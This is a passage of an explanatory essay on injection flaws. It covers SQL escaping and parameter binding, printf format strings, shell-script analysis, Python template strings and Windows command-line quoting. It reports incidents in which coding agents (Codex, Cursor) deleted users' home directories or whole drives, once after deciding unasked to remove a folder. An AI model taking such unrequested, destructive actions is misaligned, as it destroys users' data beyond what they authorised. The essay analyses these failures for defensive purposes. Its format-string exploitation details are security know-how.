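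rain.forest.puppy advised programmers to put quotes around strings, double any quotes inside them, and check that numbers contain only digits. The article's preferred remedy was to avoid raw SQL in web applications altogether. Programmers should instead call stored procedures, which are queries kept in the database itself, and pass the visitor's values to them as parameters.

A later advisory, *NT ODBC Remote Compromise* by Astley and Rain Forest Puppy, reported that the engine behind Microsoft Access databases allowed Visual Basic code inside string expressions, which could let someone run Windows commands. A value correctly quoted for SQL could therefore still contain executable code, because a second parser interpreted the string's contents. Many websites were exposed because, as Forristal told Kerner, few used the full SQL Server at the time and many used Access.

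### Escaping for one particular parser

PostgreSQL, an open-source database, provides an escaping function called `PQescapeStringConn`. It escapes characters such as quotes and backslashes, but the calling program must add the quotes around the result. The function takes the current database connection as well as the text, because correct escaping depends on the connection's settings, including the character encoding (how bytes represent characters).

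In the Japanese encoding SJIS, many characters take two bytes, and the second byte can be the same as the one for a backslash, as in the common character 表 ("table"). Escaping code that works one byte at a time mistakes that second byte for a backslash and doubles it. The server correctly reads the first two bytes as 表 and then finds a backslash that the customer never typed. If 表 was the last character of the value, the stray backslash could turn the closing quotation mark into an ordinary character, and the string would run on into the rest of the query.

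PostgreSQL's developers dealt with this problem and a related one in 2006. The related one involved malformed text, where a byte marks the start of a two-byte character but the next byte can't complete it. Escaping code often treated the next byte separately, while the server combined the two, so one could detect a quotation mark where the other didn't. Debian's *CVE-2006-2314* reproduces a vulnerability record which says that such flaws could count as "interaction errors between the client and PostgreSQL", that is, as a parser mismatch.

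According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *8.1.4 et. al. Security Release Technical Info*, making every client agree with the server seemed unworkable because so many programmers had written their own escaping code. The developers instead made the server reject malformed text and, in the risky encodings, quotation marks escaped with a backslash. The wiki describes rejecting the escaped quotation marks as only a partial solution, because the server cannot distinguish some damaged queries from valid ones. Applications that sent untrusted strings separately from the command were never vulnerable.

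### CVE-2025-1094

In 2006 the developers could put most of the blame on improvised client code. Nineteen years later they found a similar flaw in their own escaping functions. PostgreSQL's advisory *CVE-2025-1094*, with fixes dated 13 February 2025, lists four functions in libpq, the database's C client library, that could fail to neutralise quoting syntax in invalidly encoded text: `PQescapeLiteral`, `PQescapeIdentifier`, `PQescapeString` and `PQescapeStringConn`. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10.

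PostgreSQL's *Release 17.3* (2025) explains that escaped text was safe if it went straight to the database server, which checks the encoding and rejects anything invalid. The danger arose when the text first passed through `psql`, PostgreSQL's interactive terminal, or other client software, which had never checked encodings carefully. `psql` has to recognise quotation marks to find where each command ends, and an invalid character could make it end an escaped string in the wrong place. An application could therefore escape a value correctly for the server and still create an injection by writing the result into a script for `psql`.

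The advisory describes a second route, through PostgreSQL's command-line utilities. Crafted arguments could exploit these utilities when the client used the Chinese encoding BIG5 and the server used EUC_TW or MULE_INTERNAL.

Stephen Fewer of the security company Rapid7 reported the problem. *Fix handling of invalidly encoded data in escaping functions*, by Freund, describes the repair, which makes the functions return an error wherever they can. Functions that cannot report an error replace the invalid bytes with a sequence that cannot end the quotation and that the server is certain to reject. The same change covers two internal functions, `fmtId` and `appendStringLiteral`. The developers released it for all five supported versions of the database, in 17.3, 16.7, 15.11, 14.16 and 13.19.

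The PostgreSQL project warns that even the repaired escaping functions work only if the function, the server and everything in between interpret the text using the same encoding.

The repair also introduced a bug. `PQescapeLiteral` and `PQescapeIdentifier` began to ignore the length the program gave them, so a program that wanted only the first part of a string could get all of it, and might crash. PostgreSQL's *Release 14.17* (2025), issued a week later, corrected this "serious oversight". Misch and Freund, in *With GB18030, prevent SIGSEGV from reading past end of allocation*, fixed another possible crash, this one on unterminated text in a different Chinese encoding. Specialists had written and reviewed these functions, so escaping code that an application programmer or a language model improvises is unlikely to be more reliable.

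### Parsing the query before the values arrive

Parameter binding removes the need for escaping. The program sends the query with a placeholder and supplies the value beside it:

```
query     SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name = $1
values    [1] d'Arcy
```

PostgreSQL handles the query text and the values in separate steps. The server first parses the query text and works out what it refers to. PostgreSQL calls the result a prepared statement, which may still lack values, and the bind step fills them in. The parse tree is finished by the time the server inserts `d'Arcy`, so the name can only become the leaf that, according to Thielecke, programmers have in mind. The apostrophe needs no escaping because the SQL parser never reads it. An argument array protects `old logs` in the same way, because the shell never parses it.

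In libpq, a program binds parameters with `PQexecParams`, which takes the command as one string and the values as a separate list, along with their types and lengths. PostgreSQL's *Command Execution Functions* describes the function's main advantage as avoiding "tedious and error-prone quoting and escaping". If the program doesn't state a value's type, the server infers it from the query. In `WHERE phone = $1`, the value takes the type of the `phone` column. This closes the gap that Forristal found in numeric queries, because the server returns an error if a number has extra text after it.

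`PQexecParams` also allows only one command per call, whereas the older `PQexec` accepts several separated by semicolons. The restriction comes from the underlying protocol, but according to the manual, it gives some extra protection against injection.

Some database drivers only imitate binding, according to the guide *SQL Injection and Prepared Statements*, which mentions certain configurations of PDO, PHP's database interface. The programmer writes placeholders as usual, but the driver escapes the values, inserts them into the query and sends a single string, so safety again depends on whether the driver's escaping matches the server's parser. A PDO setting turns the imitation off.

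### What a placeholder cannot replace

A placeholder can stand only for a value. The server needs the table and column names to analyse a query, so they must be in the query text from the start. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists table names, column names and sort direction (`ASC` or `DESC`) as parts that a program can't bind.

A program cannot choose a sort column by passing its name as a bound parameter. Given `ORDER BY $1` and the value `name`, PostgreSQL treats `name` as text rather than a column. Every row then has the same sort key, so the server returns the rows in no particular order and reports no error.

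OWASP recommends that the program choose such parts from a fixed list. If a user asks to sort by name, the program matches the request to a column name already in its code and puts that name in the query. For the sort direction, it converts the request to a true-or-false value and uses that to select `ASC` or `DESC`. The user's text never enters the query. Some programs still skip this step. A February 2026 record in the vulnerability database GCVE describes a critical injection flaw in the `ORDER BY` clause of FacturaScripts, an open-source accounting program.

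Binding also doesn't protect a value from parsers that read it later. SQL's `LIKE` operator compares text with a pattern in which an underscore matches any single character, so a search for `may_1` also finds `may-1`, even if the program bound the value. Stored procedures can have a worse version of this problem. If a procedure inserts a bound parameter into a new query string and runs it, the database can again read the value as SQL code. OWASP advises auditors to look for the commands that run such strings.

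### How common the flaw remains

MySQL has had prepared statements since 2004. In March 2024, CISA and the FBI still found it necessary to issue *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), after a campaign against users of a file-transfer product made by Progress. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites a count by the security firm Emsisoft of 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million people.

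CISA and the FBI want software makers to use parameterized queries, their term for binding, by default. They suggest automatic checks on proposed code changes and libraries that make the safe method the easiest one. They call cleaning up the input instead "brittle" and say attackers can often get round it. OWASP likewise ranks binding first among its defences and escaping last. It labels escaping "strongly discouraged" because it cannot guarantee that escaping will prevent every injection.

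SQL injection is still among the most frequently reported flaws. The *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it second, up from third the year before. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, compiled the list from 39,080 vulnerability records. GCVE lists 28,615 records that refer to SQL injection, accumulated over many years. These counts cover only reported flaws, so they don't give the share of database queries that are unsafe. But they suggest that making a good remedy available isn't enough to replace a bad habit.

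CISA and the FBI attribute the persistence of SQL injection to developers' inattention. That is probably the main cause, but the limits of binding may also contribute. A bound parameter can't supply a column name, so a programmer who needs a sortable table has to build part of the query as a string, and can easily build the rest the same way.

The ranking is also relevant to agents that work mainly through a shell. Operating-system command injection is only ninth on MITRE's list, but attackers are known to have exploited 20 of the vulnerabilities in that category, compared with four for SQL injection.

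### When a model writes the query

OWASP says binding makes the developer "define all SQL code first" and pass in the values later. An attacker who controls a value then cannot change the intent of the query. That intent is the developer's, expressed in the fixed SQL text. Binding prevents the values from changing this text, but it preserves the developer's intent only if the text expresses it correctly.

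An agent may write both. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete d'Arcy's cancelled orders, and the agent sends this:

```
query     DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer = $1
values    [1] d'Arcy
```

The name arrives intact, but the database deletes all of d'Arcy's orders because the query doesn't limit the deletion to cancelled ones. The database would receive the same query whether the agent decided to delete every order, which is bad judgement, or meant to delete only the cancelled ones, which is intent loss. In theSQL query, intent loss occurs in the query text, the one part of the message that is trusted when parameters are bound.

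Binding is still useful here because an agent often copies values from files, web pages or earlier query results, and some of them will contain apostrophes or text that resembles SQL. When those values are bound, they can't alter the query the agent wrote. But even if a database tool offers separate fields for the query and its values, the model can write the surname straight into the query text, and the server can't distinguish a carefully chosen string from one that was pasted in.

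Agents that reach the database through a shell have a further difficulty, because SQL and the shell use the same quotation marks under different rules. Here the agent has doubled the apostrophe correctly for SQL and then put single quotes around the whole query for the shell:

```
SQL text          SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name = 'd''Arcy'
shell command     psql -c 'SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name = 'd''Arcy''
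psql receives     SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name = dArcy
```

The shell removes every quotation mark. It treats the mark before `d` as the end of the quoted string, and each of the two pairs that follow as an empty string. The database then looks for a column named `darcy` and normally reports an error. Double quotes around the query would have worked here, but they would break a query with a placeholder, because the shell reads `$1` as one of its own variables and usually replaces it with nothing.

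Developers can ensure that queries again have a trusted author by writing them themselves and letting the model supply only the values. The query for cancelled orders would then always contain its condition. This makes the agent less flexible, because it can perform only the operations that developers anticipated. It can also still choose the wrong operation.

When an agent has to write its own queries, OWASP's advice on permissions matters more than its advice on binding. OWASP recommends giving each database account only the access it needs, such as permission to read certain tables but not change them. With a read-only account, the server would have rejected the deletion of d'Arcy's orders, whatever the reason for the missing condition. Read-only access would not stop a badly written `SELECT` from returning the wrong customers, and the agent could base its next action on that result.

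## Format strings, and a session log run as a script

In an SQL injection, part of a value becomes query text. A program can make the same mistake with a whole value, even without quotation marks, by putting it where a parser reads it as instructions. C programmers did this for years with `printf`, and in August 2026 a user of OpenAI's Codex reported that the agent had done something similar with a log file.

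### The small program inside printf

`printf` is the C language's standard function for printing text. Its first argument, the format string, determines what it does with the others:

```
printf("%s owes %d euros\n", name, amount);
```

`printf` goes through the format string from left to right and copies ordinary characters to the output. A percent sign starts a directive. `%s` prints the next argument as text, and `%d` prints the next one as a whole number. If `name` is d'Arcy and `amount` is 40, the output is `d'Arcy owes 40 euros`. The apostrophe is harmless, and a percent sign in the name would be too, because `printf` looks for directives only in its first argument.

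The format string is therefore a small program, and `printf` has no way to check it against the other arguments. *FormatGuard*, by Cowan, Barringer and colleagues, explains that C passes a variable number of arguments without recording their number or types. Each directive takes some bytes from the stack, an area of memory that holds arguments and other working data. If there are more directives than arguments, `printf` keeps reading and treats whatever comes next in memory as an argument.

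Most directives only read memory, but `%n` writes to it. It treats the next argument as an address and stores there the number of bytes printed so far.

A programmer who wants to print a message held in the variable `msg` can do it in two ways:

```
printf("%s", msg);     msg is data
printf(msg);           msg is the format string
```

For most messages, `printf(message)` and `printf("%s", message)` produce the same output. The first is six bytes shorter, and CGSecurity's *Avoiding security holes when developing an application* describes leaving out those six bytes as enough to compromise a program. Cowan and colleagues say programmers had used the shorter form for years because it worked and was easier to type.

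Suppose the message is `50% discount`. The longer form prints it correctly. In the shorter form, `printf` parses `% d` as a directive, since C allows a space after the percent sign. It prints whatever number is where the argument should have been, followed by `iscount`. The customer sees a meaningless number even though nobody attacked the program.

An attacker can supply enough directives to reach a suitable place in memory, then add `%n` to change almost any part of the program's data. The program could prevent this by escaping each percent sign as `%%`, which `printf` prints as a single percent sign. The longer form needs no escaping because `printf` never parses `msg`.

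### From ProFTPD to WU-FTPD

Tymm Twillman found the first known format-string bug while auditing the source code of ProFTPD 1.2.0pre6, a file-transfer server. The maintainers and a Linux security mailing list received the basic details in early September 1999, and the public mailing list BugTraq received them later that month. A few other people wrote attacks but did not release them immediately.

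The flaw became widely known in June 2000, when someone found it in another file-transfer server, WU-FTPD. Cowan and colleagues write that an attacker could get a remote shell, possibly with full administrator rights, by sending a vulnerable program a single packet. *Detecting Format String Vulnerabilities with Type Qualifiers* (Shankar, Talwar and colleagues, 2001) reports that experts had found such flaws in dozens of widely used, security-critical systems, and that attackers were exploiting them on a large scale.

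The web language PHP was vulnerable only in an unusual configuration with extra logging. The faulty call was to `syslog`, which writes to the system's log and, like `printf`, takes a format string. Cowan and colleagues point out that security-conscious administrators often turn up logging, which could make their systems vulnerable.

### Constant formats, warnings and limits on %n

The simplest repair is to write a constant format string such as `"%s"` and pass the text as a separate argument. Enforcing this everywhere is harder because many programs, especially those that translate their messages, choose their format strings at run time. A `printf` that accepted only constants would break them. Removing `%n` would break other programs, because it is part of the C standard and some software uses it.

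Checking tools therefore looked for narrower patterns. Alan DeKok's PScan searched C code for calls in which the format string was the last argument and was not a constant. This catches `printf(msg)` but not a translated format string followed by values. GCC, a widely used C compiler, already had an option that warned about every non-constant format string, including legitimate ones. Joseph Myers added a narrower warning, similar to PScan's, to a pre-release version of GCC.

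Shankar and colleagues' method instead marks text from outside the program as tainted and infers which other variables that text can reach. If tainted text can reach the format argument, the tool reports an error before the program runs. The drawback, according to Cowan and colleagues, is that someone has to annotate the functions that collect input.

Other defences worked while the program was running. A library called libformat stopped a program if a format string contained `%n` and was stored in writable memory, as text from a user would be. C allows both conditions, so libformat could also stop a harmless program. Another library, libsafe, rejected a `%n` that would overwrite a function's return address, which controls where the program goes when the function ends.

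FormatGuard, by Cowan and colleagues, compared the number of directives in a format string with the number of arguments supplied. The compiler's preprocessor counted the arguments, and a wrapper around `printf` counted the directives. The wrapper used the parsing function from glibc, the C library that supplied `printf`, so that the wrapper and `printf` would parse a format string the same way. If the string required more arguments than the program had supplied, FormatGuard logged an attack and ended the program.

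The developers tested FormatGuard against real attacks on eight vulnerable programs, and it stopped six. It failed on WU-FTPD, which contained its own version of `printf` and so never called the protected one, and on gftp, which used similar functions from a different library. FormatGuard produced no false alarms on the company's own machines, but about 70 of some 500 software packages needed changes before they would compile with it. An attacker could still make a program shut down, which Shankar and colleagues count as a weakness of both FormatGuard and libformat. They recommend combining such run-time checks with checks made before the program runs.

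### Why shell scripts were harder to check

The compiler warnings are possible because the format string has a fixed position in each of a short list of C functions. A tool can find that argument and check whether the programmer wrote a constant there, without having to predict what a user will type.

In a shell command, the program's name is the first word left after expansion, not counting any variable assignments at the front. In `$viewer notes.txt`, the variable `viewer` should hold the name of a program that displays files. If it is empty, the shell drops it and tries to run `notes.txt` as the program. A reader can't tell from the line alone whether this will happen.

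Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) name two further obstacles in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*. A script's effects depend on the files and settings it finds, and most of its work happens inside separate programs that a checker can't easily examine. They illustrate this with two attempted repairs of the Steam script that deleted users' files. The first deletes only if the path is not the root directory. The second has `=` instead of `!=`, so it deletes only if the path is the root directory. ShellCheck, which matches patterns in a script's text, recognises neither that the first is safe nor that the second is certain to do damage.

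A newer tool, SaSh, can make such distinctions. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, describes how it simulates a script with symbols in place of unknown values. At Steam's `cd` command, it follows both success and failure, and finds that failure leads to the disastrous deletion. It gave this warning in 4.8 seconds on the full 450-line script, and did not give it for a repaired version.

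SaSh found 115 of 116 documented bugs in 61 shell programs, while ShellCheck found 42. SaSh raised no false alarms on the corrected programs. Its developers had derived the kinds of error it looks for by reviewing the same collection, so the score probably overstates its performance. The 70 previously unknown bugs it found in 44 open-source projects are better evidence that it works on unfamiliar scripts.

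So shell scripts can be checked mechanically, but this takes far more machinery than the C warning. SaSh needs a description of what each external command does. To limit the number of possibilities, it also assumes that commands succeed unless the script explicitly handles failure.

### Template strings in Python

Python programmers often build text with f-strings, which insert values directly. If `folder` holds `old logs`, then `f"rm -r {folder}"` immediately becomes `rm -r old logs`, and a function that receives this string can't separate the value from the rest. *PEP 501* (Coghlan and Humrich, 2015), a proposal to change Python, warned that f-strings used for shell commands or SQL queries could be open to injection.

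They later withdrew the proposal in favour of Baker, van Rossum and colleagues (2024), in *PEP 750*, whose template strings became part of Python 3.14 in October 2025. A template string looks like an f-string with a `t` in front, but Python keeps the parts separate:

```
written        t"rm -r {folder}"
fixed text     "rm -r " and ""
value          "old logs"
```

A template always has one more piece of fixed text than it has values, so the last piece here is empty. A library function receives the whole template and determines how the parts combine. For a shell command, it could quote the value or, better, build the argument array `rm`, `-r`, `old logs`. For a database query, it could bind the value as a parameter.

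The function can also handle each value according to its position. In Baker and colleagues' example for web pages, it puts quotation marks around a value inside a tag and escapes a value in the text between tags.

Python doesn't let programmers join a template to an ordinary string, because the string could be either fixed text or a value. The programmer has to specify which by wrapping the string in the matching type, a choice that `printf(msg)` never required. Python also has no standard way to turn a template into finished text, so a programmer can't bypass the library function by converting the template directly.

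The separation helps only if the function that receives the template makes use of it. Baker and colleagues show that a few lines of code can join the parts exactly as an f-string would, with the same risks. They also expect reliable functions for a complex language such as HTML to take a lot of work to write. If an agent types the folder's name directly into the template, as in `t"rm -r old logs"`, Python treats the name as fixed text and the library has no value to protect.

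### Codex issue 36937

On 4 August 2026, a Windows user reported that the command-line version of Codex had deleted their home directory when it was supposed to be auditing old session files. The report is number 36937 in Codex's public bug tracker, and Vaughan retells it in a blog post in *Data as Code*. The account of what happened on the machine relies on the user's word.

Codex saves a log of each session as a JSONL file, a text file with one JSON record per line. The first record describes the session, according to the Docs.rs documentation for *gate4agent 0.2.29*, a third-party program that reads these logs. In the user's file, this record also contained the model's basic instructions, copied word for word from a file that OpenAI ships with Codex. The instructions included examples of commands the model must never run, including one that deletes `$HOME` and everything in it.

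To inspect the log, Codex wrote a bash command that had the log's path in program position. Vaughan does not reproduce the command, so it is unclear how the path got there. The difference between the two positions is easy to see with a harmless file:

```
cat notes.txt      prints the file
bash notes.txt     runs the file as a script
```

Suppose `notes.txt` contains this line:

```
Never type `date` here
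```

`cat` prints the line. The backticks mark `date` as code in Markdown, but in bash they are an older form of the command substitution `$(...)`. Bash therefore runs `date` and inserts its output into the line before it looks for a program called `Never` and reports that none exists.

According to the report, the forbidden command in the log ran in the same way. The log's JSON format didn't prevent this. JSON's escaping leaves backticks and dollar signs unchanged because they have no special meaning in JSON, but Bash runs command substitutions and expands variables even between double quotes, such as those around a JSON string.

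```
                    backtick          $HOME
Markdown            marks code        ordinary text
JSON string         ordinary text     ordinary text
bash, in "..."      runs a command    path of the home directory
```

Codex had therefore written a valid log. A JSON parser would have recovered the instructions exactly, and a Markdown viewer would have displayed the forbidden command as an example, but bash treated it as a command to run.

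Vaughan adds that the agent's command discarded error messages and ignored the exit status, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. Any errors from bash about the rest of the record would have been lost, and Codex continued as if nothing had gone wrong.

This is a clearer example of intent loss than the deletions involving a tilde, because an agent auditing a log has to read it and has no reason to run it. The explanation fits bash's rules, and part of it is easy to check because Codex's source code is public and Vaughan names the file that contains the instructions. The sequence of events on the user's computer is much harder to confirm. The issue was still open on 18 August, and OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. Sottiaux's explanation of Codex's July deletions, which Willison reproduced, came almost three weeks before this report and concerned a different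 mistake with `$HOME`.

### Keeping the log out of program position

Correct quoting would not have saved the user's files. Codex could have quoted the log's path, or passed `bash` and the path as an argument array, and bash would still have run the log. `printf(msg)` has the same problem, since `msg` arrives intact but `printf` treats it as the format string.

Checking the command for dangerous text would not have helped either. Vaughan notes that Codex 0.147.0 recognises more forms of forced deletion than earlier versions, but the command Codex wrote here contained only the path of a log. The `rm` appeared once bash started reading the file. To catch it in advance, a checker would have had to open the log and analyse it as a script.

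Vaughan also argues that the mistake bypassed Codex's Windows sandbox, because the log did not go through the usual steps for a tool call. This is doubtful, because Codex itself ran the bash command, and a sandbox that restricts a program's permissions normally restricts whatever that program starts. Vaughan doesn't say which permission setting the user had chosen. If the sandbox was off, or allowed access to the home directory, the deletion could have happened without a bypass.

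The blog post calls the incident a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 paper by Norman Hardy. Hardy's example was a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user named that file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The comparison fits only loosely, because Hardy's user needed the compiler's permission to overwrite the file, while the user's own account in the Codex case could already delete the home directory. The log's position in the command explains the damage better.

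Vaughan proposes that OpenAI describe forbidden commands in words, or encode the backticks before writing them to a log. That would make the instructions safer, but the log also records messages and tool output, which can also contain commands. Vaughan makes the same point about session logs in general.

A more direct remedy is to check the type of any file in program position before bash runs it. Like the C compiler's warning, this check examines only that position and needs no list of dangerous commands. A rule against running `.jsonl` files would have been enough here. File type is a weaker test in general, because shell scripts are ordinary text files and bash doesn't require them to have a particular extension.

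The check also has to run before the command does. Vaughan offers a sample script to block bash from running `.jsonl` files, but sets it up as a hook that runs after a tool has been used, when the home directory would already be gone.

For reading logs, Vaughan recommends `cat` or `jq`, a program for searching JSON. `jq` also has a program position, because its first argument is a short program in `jq`'s query language and its second is the file. An agent could confuse the two, but `jq`'s language has no instruction for deleting files, so putting the log's path first would normally just cause a syntax error. Removing `%n` from `printf` would have limited the damage in the same way, but too many C programs depended on it.

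## Windows command lines and the folder deletions of 2026

On Unix, a program that passes `rm`, `-r` and `old logs` as an argument array can rely on them arriving as three separate strings. Windows doesn't guarantee this, because it starts each program with a single line of text. In 2026, coding agents on Windows wiped entire drives while trying to remove one small folder. In several of these cases, the agent had put a quoted path inside another pair of quotation marks and sent it from one shell to another.

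### One string for each process

A Windows program starts another by calling `CreateProcess`, which takes the new program's command line as one string. The new program parses that string itself, as Microsoft explains in a comparison with Unix. According to Microsoft's *Everyone quotes command line arguments the wrong way*, libraries "conspire to provide the illusion" of separate arguments. The parent program joins its arguments into one string, and the new program splits the string before its main code begins. A programming language can therefore offer an argument array on Windows, but only the string is passed between the programs.

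In principle, every program could split the string differently. Most follow the rules of Microsoft's C library and of a Windows function called `CommandLineToArgvW`. Spaces separate arguments unless they are between quotation marks. A backslash is an ordinary character unless it belongs to a run of backslashes directly before a quotation mark. Microsoft's *CommandLineToArgvW function (shellapi.h)* gives the exact rule for those runs:

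- 2n backslashes and a quotation mark produce n backslashes, and the mark opens or closes a quoted stretch.
- 2n + 1 backslashes and a quotation mark produce n backslashes and an ordinary quotation mark.

Here is the effect on an imaginary program, `show.exe`, that prints its arguments. Bars mark the boundaries between them.

```
command line                           arguments
show.exe "C:\old logs" notes.txt       C:\old logs | notes.txt
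show.exe "C:\old logs\" notes.txt      C:\old logs" notes.txt
show.exe "C:\old logs\\" notes.txt     C:\old logs\ | notes.txt
```

In the middle line, the folder's path ends with a backslash, which is normal on Windows. The backslash turns the closing quotation mark into an ordinary character, so the quoted text continues and includes the next argument.

Microsoft's *What's up with the strange treatment of quotation marks and backslashes* (2010) explains that the rule is awkward because Windows paths are full of backslashes, and the rule lets people put quotation marks around a path without doubling every backslash. Raymond Chen, who wrote the article, would have preferred other rules but says Microsoft can't change these now that it has shipped and documented them.

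Windows supplies this parser but no function that turns a list of arguments back into a command line. The C library's functions for starting programs accept a list but join it with spaces and add no quotation marks, so `argument 1` and `argument 2` arrive as four arguments. Many programs only put quotation marks around each argument, which fails when an argument contains a quotation mark or ends in a backslash. The Microsoft engineer who described these failures published a short function that quotes arguments correctly by adding backslashes only where a quotation mark follows.

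### The rules of cmd.exe and PowerShell

The function is enough when one program starts another directly, but often the line first goes through `cmd.exe`, the older of the two shells that come with Windows. Microsoft describes `cmd` as essentially a text preprocessor. It replaces variables, handles symbols such as `>` and `|`, and passes the line on without dividing it into arguments.

`cmd` uses quotation marks to decide which symbols to leave alone, but it doesn't recognise a backslash as protecting a quotation mark. Microsoft's article demonstrates this with a harmless command like the following, where `>\\.\nul` should discard the program's output:

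```
show "hello\"world" >\\.\nul
```

Under the C library's rules, the quoted stretch runs from `hello` to `world`. `cmd` ends it right after the backslash and starts a new one after `world`. This puts the `>` inside quotation marks, so `cmd` passes it on as text, and `show` receives `>\\.\nul` as a second argument and prints it. The same mismatch can cause `cmd` to act on a symbol that the programmer believed was safely quoted. According to the article, this is a security problem when the argument comes from someone untrusted.

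Its remedy is to encode each argument for the C library and then put a caret, `cmd`'s escape character, before every special symbol, including the quotation marks. The caret step is correct only if `cmd` will read the line, so the programmer again has to know how many parsers the line will pass through. A reader commented below the article that the method fails when the program's path contains spaces.

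Even the program's name can be parsed in two ways. Microsoft (2011) shows that typing the unquoted path of WordPad, which is in `C:\Program Files`, makes `cmd` report that it can't find `C:\Program`. `CreateProcess` would have tried the text up to each space in turn and eventually started WordPad.

Agents often use `cmd /c`, which starts `cmd` to run one command. Microsoft's *cmd* lists five conditions that must all hold for `cmd` to keep the quotation marks around that command. For instance, there must be exactly one pair of marks, and the text between them must be the name of an executable file. Otherwise, `cmd` strips the opening and closing marks. A deletion command that contains a quoted path and is itself enclosed in quotation marks has two pairs, so `cmd` removes the outer pair.

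PowerShell, the newer shell, has a third set of rules. Its escape character is the backtick. Microsoft's *about_Parsing* states that PowerShell doesn't treat the backslash as an escape character.

```
                  escape character            backslash before "
C library         backslash, only before "    protects the mark
cmd.exe           caret                       ordinary character
PowerShell        backtick                    ordinary character
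```

When PowerShell runs an external program, it parses the arguments and then joins them into one string with spaces between them. In Microsoft's example, someone types `cmd /c echo "a|b"` to print `a|b`. PowerShell removes the quotation marks, so `cmd` treats the bar as an instruction to send the output of `echo a` to a program called `b`. It then reports that no such program exists.

PowerShell 7.3 improved how it passes arguments that contain quotation marks. But by default on Windows it still uses the old method for `cmd.exe` and for batch files, which are scripts that `cmd` runs, so an agent that calls `cmd /c` from an up-to-date PowerShell still gets the old behaviour.

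### Rust and batch files

`cmd` has caused trouble even for the experts who maintain the standard library of Rust, a programming language known for its emphasis on safety. They guaranteed in the documentation that Rust's `Command` interface, which takes arguments as a list, would pass them on unchanged, without a shell evaluating them. Albini (2024), in *CVE-2024-24576*, announced on 9 April that this was untrue for batch files on Windows. Windows runs batch files through `cmd.exe`, even when the programmer hasn't asked for a shell.

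The library had special escaping for this case, but it missed some inputs, so an attacker who controlled an argument could run other commands. The Rust team rated the flaw critical for programs that pass untrusted arguments to batch files. The flaw did not affect other uses of `Command` or other operating systems.

The Rust team could not find a way to escape arguments correctly for `cmd` in every case. In Rust 1.77.2, it improved the escaping and made `Command` return an error when it cannot escape an argument safely. PostgreSQL's developers took the same approach with their escaping functions in 2025. An error is much better for an agent than a damaged argument, because the agent can read the message and try something else.

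The repair was incomplete. In September, Albini (2024) explained in *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2024-43402)* that the library recognised batch files by the end of their names, but Windows changes certain names before using them. The library could therefore miss a file that Windows would run as a batch file. The team rated the flaw low severity because it required unusual conditions, and fixed it in Rust 1.81.0.

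So on Windows, passing a list protects `old logs` only if the library encodes the list for the program that will split it back into arguments. The agents in the following cases wrote the escaping themselves, with no such library between their text and `cmd`.

### The F: drive

In February 2026 a Reddit user described asking Codex, running GPT-5.3, to remove `__pycache__` folders, where Python keeps compiled copies of code. According to Gizmochina, Codex wrote a PowerShell script that instead deleted the contents of the user's F: drive, including project files and Docker data. The user recovered some of the data from backups.

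The script passed each deletion to `cmd /c`, which ran `rmdir`, the `cmd` command for removing folders. The `/s` option also removes everything inside the folder, and `/q` skips the confirmation prompt. Codex had used backslashes to escape the quotation marks around the path. According to Gizmochina, the path "was effectively reduced to just" a backslash, which on Windows means the root of the current drive.

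Herter (2026), in *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*, gives the same explanation and adds that PowerShell would have needed backticks. TechRounder's *When Your AI Deletes Your Drive* says the command was effectively `rmdir /s /q F:\` and ran on every pass through the script's loop.

These articles agree, but they all retell one Reddit post, and none reproduces the complete line that Codex wrote. Part of the explanation may also come from Codex's own later account of the error. The loss of the drive's contents is good evidence that the target was the root, but it is less certain how the path became a backslash.

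Itdaily's *ChatGPT Codex erases hard drive after minor typo* partly blames the developer and warns about small errors in prompts. According to the other accounts, the user's request was ordinary and the faulty escaping was in the agent's script. The word "typo" is also a little misleading, because Codex seems to have used a familiar convention where it didn't apply. A backslash before a quotation mark is correct in JSON, in Bash and under the C library's rules.

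Itdaily reports that Codex admitted a "destructive error". The coverage includes no reply from OpenAI about this case.

### The folder named qa,comma

Another Codex user posted *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows* on OpenAI's forum. The agent had been cleaning up after a test and wanted to delete a small temporary folder, `qa,comma`, inside a workspace called `data_scrubbing`. It ran this from PowerShell:

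```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""
```

The agent was right to try to quote the name, since Microsoft lists the comma among the characters that need quotation marks in `cmd`. The command should have finished almost at once, but it ran for about 14 seconds until the tool's time limit stopped it. The workspace folder still existed afterwards, but nearly everything in it was gone, and a second attempt to delete `qa,comma` got a file-not-found error from Windows.

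The user's most plausible explanation is that `rmdir` lost its argument or parsed it incorrectly, and so targeted the current folder or some wider path. Windows won't remove the folder a program is working in, but it will remove the contents, which would leave an empty workspace like this one. The user labels the steps for reproducing the failure a hypothesis.

The evidence for a wrong target is fairly good, because removing one test folder wouldn't take 14 seconds or empty the workspace. No record shows which path `rmdir` used. The user doesn't mention losing anything outside the workspace, so it isn't clear that the target was the root of the drive, as it was on F:.

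OpenAI agreed, in a reply signed Taylor, that the command may have deleted far more than the temporary folder. Taylor mentioned similar reports from other users, escalated the case for investigation and asked for any further logs. Taylor neither confirmed nor rejected the user's explanation.

### Cursor on 15 June

The best-documented case comes from Cursor's forum, where a user posted *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. On 15 June 2026 the user asked Cursor's agent to move a project folder from the Desktop to the D: drive. The move succeeded. The agent then decided, without being asked, to delete the empty folder left behind, whose Chinese name means roughly "security analysis":

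```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"c:\Users\...\Desktop\安防分析\""
```

About 200 GB disappeared from the C: drive, including most of the installed software, and the user had to reinstall Windows. (The post describes free space falling from 400 GB to 200 GB, presumably a mistake for used space, since deleting files frees space.) Cursor's data folders survived, and the user backed them up before reinstalling. The user later had another model, GLM-5.2, search the backup for the conversation.

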